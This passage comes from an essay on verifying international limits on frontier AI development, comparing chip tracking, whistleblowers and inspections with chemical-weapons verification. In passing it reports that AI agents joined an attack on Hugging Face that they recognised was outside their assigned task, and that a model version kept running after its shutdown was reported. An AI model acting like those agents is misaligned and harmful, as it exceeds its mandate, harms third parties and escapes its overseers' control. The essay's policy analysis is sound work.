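More AI chips can be traced through sales records than through satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has linked only 15 per cent of them to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a secret data centre, and ten times the size of the largest site in the table.

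New chips should be much easier to follow. Only three firms make the fast memory that advanced AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record every new chip and follow it to a monitored data centre. If they succeeded, inspectors searching for hidden sites would only need to look for chips sold before the treaty began. This is a good reason to start keeping records early, because every year without them adds to the chips inspectors would later have to find.

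Trade records also helped to expose Iraq's VX programme, but the chemical industry has no bottleneck equivalent to AI chips. Chips also last for years, whereas a factory can turn a chemical ingredient into something else within hours. However, Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether tracking is technically feasible, not how the United States and China would check each other's records or what either would do after finding a violation.

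### People who might talk

Three of the six methods that Baker and colleagues propose depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. These need no new technology, so states could use them first. Nuclear inspectors, too, have often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from their own work.

The proposed whistleblower programme would let employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so they would know if these were false. Monitors would meet them regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them unnoticed. Employees could also report anonymously and receive rewards. Vil Mirzayanov had none of this support when he revealed the Novichok programme.

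Baker and colleagues count 287 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-4, 85 of them core contributors, and 1,254 credited with work on Google's Gemini. If each person independently had a one in a thousand chance of speaking out in a given year, as in the earlier illustration about Soviet chemists, the chance that at least one would do so would be 25 per cent for a team the size of GPT-4's and 71 per cent for one the size of Gemini's. If a government kept the secret among 85 carefully chosen people, the chance would fall to 8 per cent. The counts leave out many electricians, builders and suppliers who might also notice something.

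AI may weaken this method by replacing some of the staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require developers to train AI systems working as engineers to report violations. The Hugging Face attack is a reason for caution, because many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. But nobody had specifically trained them to report such behaviour, so the case does not show that the idea would fail.

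Neither Baker and colleagues nor Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the overall chance of catching a secret project. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six methods had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching one in a given year. The chance that at least one method would catch it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 per cent. The three technical methods would be little help against a secret site with unregistered chips, and the other three would give 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. That is probably too high, because these methods are not independent. A state that frightens its staff out of reporting a violation will also make them careful in interviews.

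### What would stay hidden

Baker and colleagues deliberately leave small training runs out of their scheme. To monitor them, governments would have to watch small companies, universities and perhaps home computers, and random checks might not distinguish a small violation from a measuring error. Leaving these runs out protects privacy, but the resulting gap in monitoring grows as training methods improve.

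If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third of its level each year, a project that needs 10,000 chips now will need about 1,000 in a little over two years, and its cooling plant will look like a hospital's. New methods also let developers split training among several distant sites, none of which has to be large. Baker and colleagues conclude that monitoring probably cannot hold back a particular ability forever, but that it would give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

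Monitors would find it even harder to see the research behind such improvements, because a better training method may exist only as a few pages of code or in a researcher's memory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether states are obeying limits on research, some of them aimed at secret projects. It ranks them by an informal judgment of costs and benefits, so they are candidates for testing and have not been shown to work.

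Copies of a model's weights are also hard to count, even for their owner. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack and locked away their weights. On 29 July it found another version still running. OpenAI had full access to its own computers and strong reason to be thorough. A foreign inspector would have less access, and a thief could keep a copy on a storage device that fits in a bag.

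Finally, a developer can use a powerful model without releasing it. Baker and colleagues note that if a company used a forbidden model only for its own AI research, outsiders might see no economic or military effects for some time. OpenAI had no plans to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, which a small number of its staff used for research. The public learned what the model could do because it attacked another company, much as the Matsumoto attack led the police to Aum's sarin plant.

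### Chemical traces and AI traces

At the largest scale, AI development is probably easier to detect than nerve agent production. One laboratory can make enough poison for an assassination, and a chemical weapons plant may look like any other chemical plant. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips needs equipment from a few known suppliers and about 130 megawatts of power.

But size does not guarantee discovery, as Germany's wartime tabun plant showed. Finding a data centre also reveals much less than finding a nerve agent because AI chips, like chlorine, have both permitted and forbidden uses. A building full of them looks the same from outside whether they are training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather, so a monitor has to see the records or measure the chips at work to tell the difference.

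AI attacks are harder to attribute than gas attacks because more people have the means to carry them out. Investigators of gas attacks have often identified the attacker by ruling out everyone who lacked the means. Only Italy had an air force that could have gassed the Ethiopians, and Assad's opponents had no helicopters. But anyone with a suitable model and enough computers might have attacked Hugging Face, including people who had downloaded a model for free. The company's detailed records showed what the attacker did, but were not enough to narrow the suspects to one.

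Attribution took nine days, which is the best evidence on the other side. Digital records can be far more precise than a blood sample, and OpenAI matched its own to the victim's within a day of the alert. But attribution was fast mostly because OpenAI cooperated. Syria's new government similarly helped inspectors find in 17 months what Assad's had hidden for about 12 years. If OpenAI had denied everything and deleted its files, Hugging Face would have had only a server's name and a suspicion.

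Even when an attack is correctly attributed, it may be unclear who is to blame. The attacker might be a customer of the company that owns the computers, or a company acting for its government. The owner of the agents might not have wanted the attack, as OpenAI did not, in which case a ban based on purpose would not clearly apply. Baker and colleagues propose requiring companies and governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice, and treating silence as a sign of complicity. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to explain why it waited until 10 September to tell Australia about the Medicare incident. But a company that stays silent can be caught only if someone else discovers the incident.
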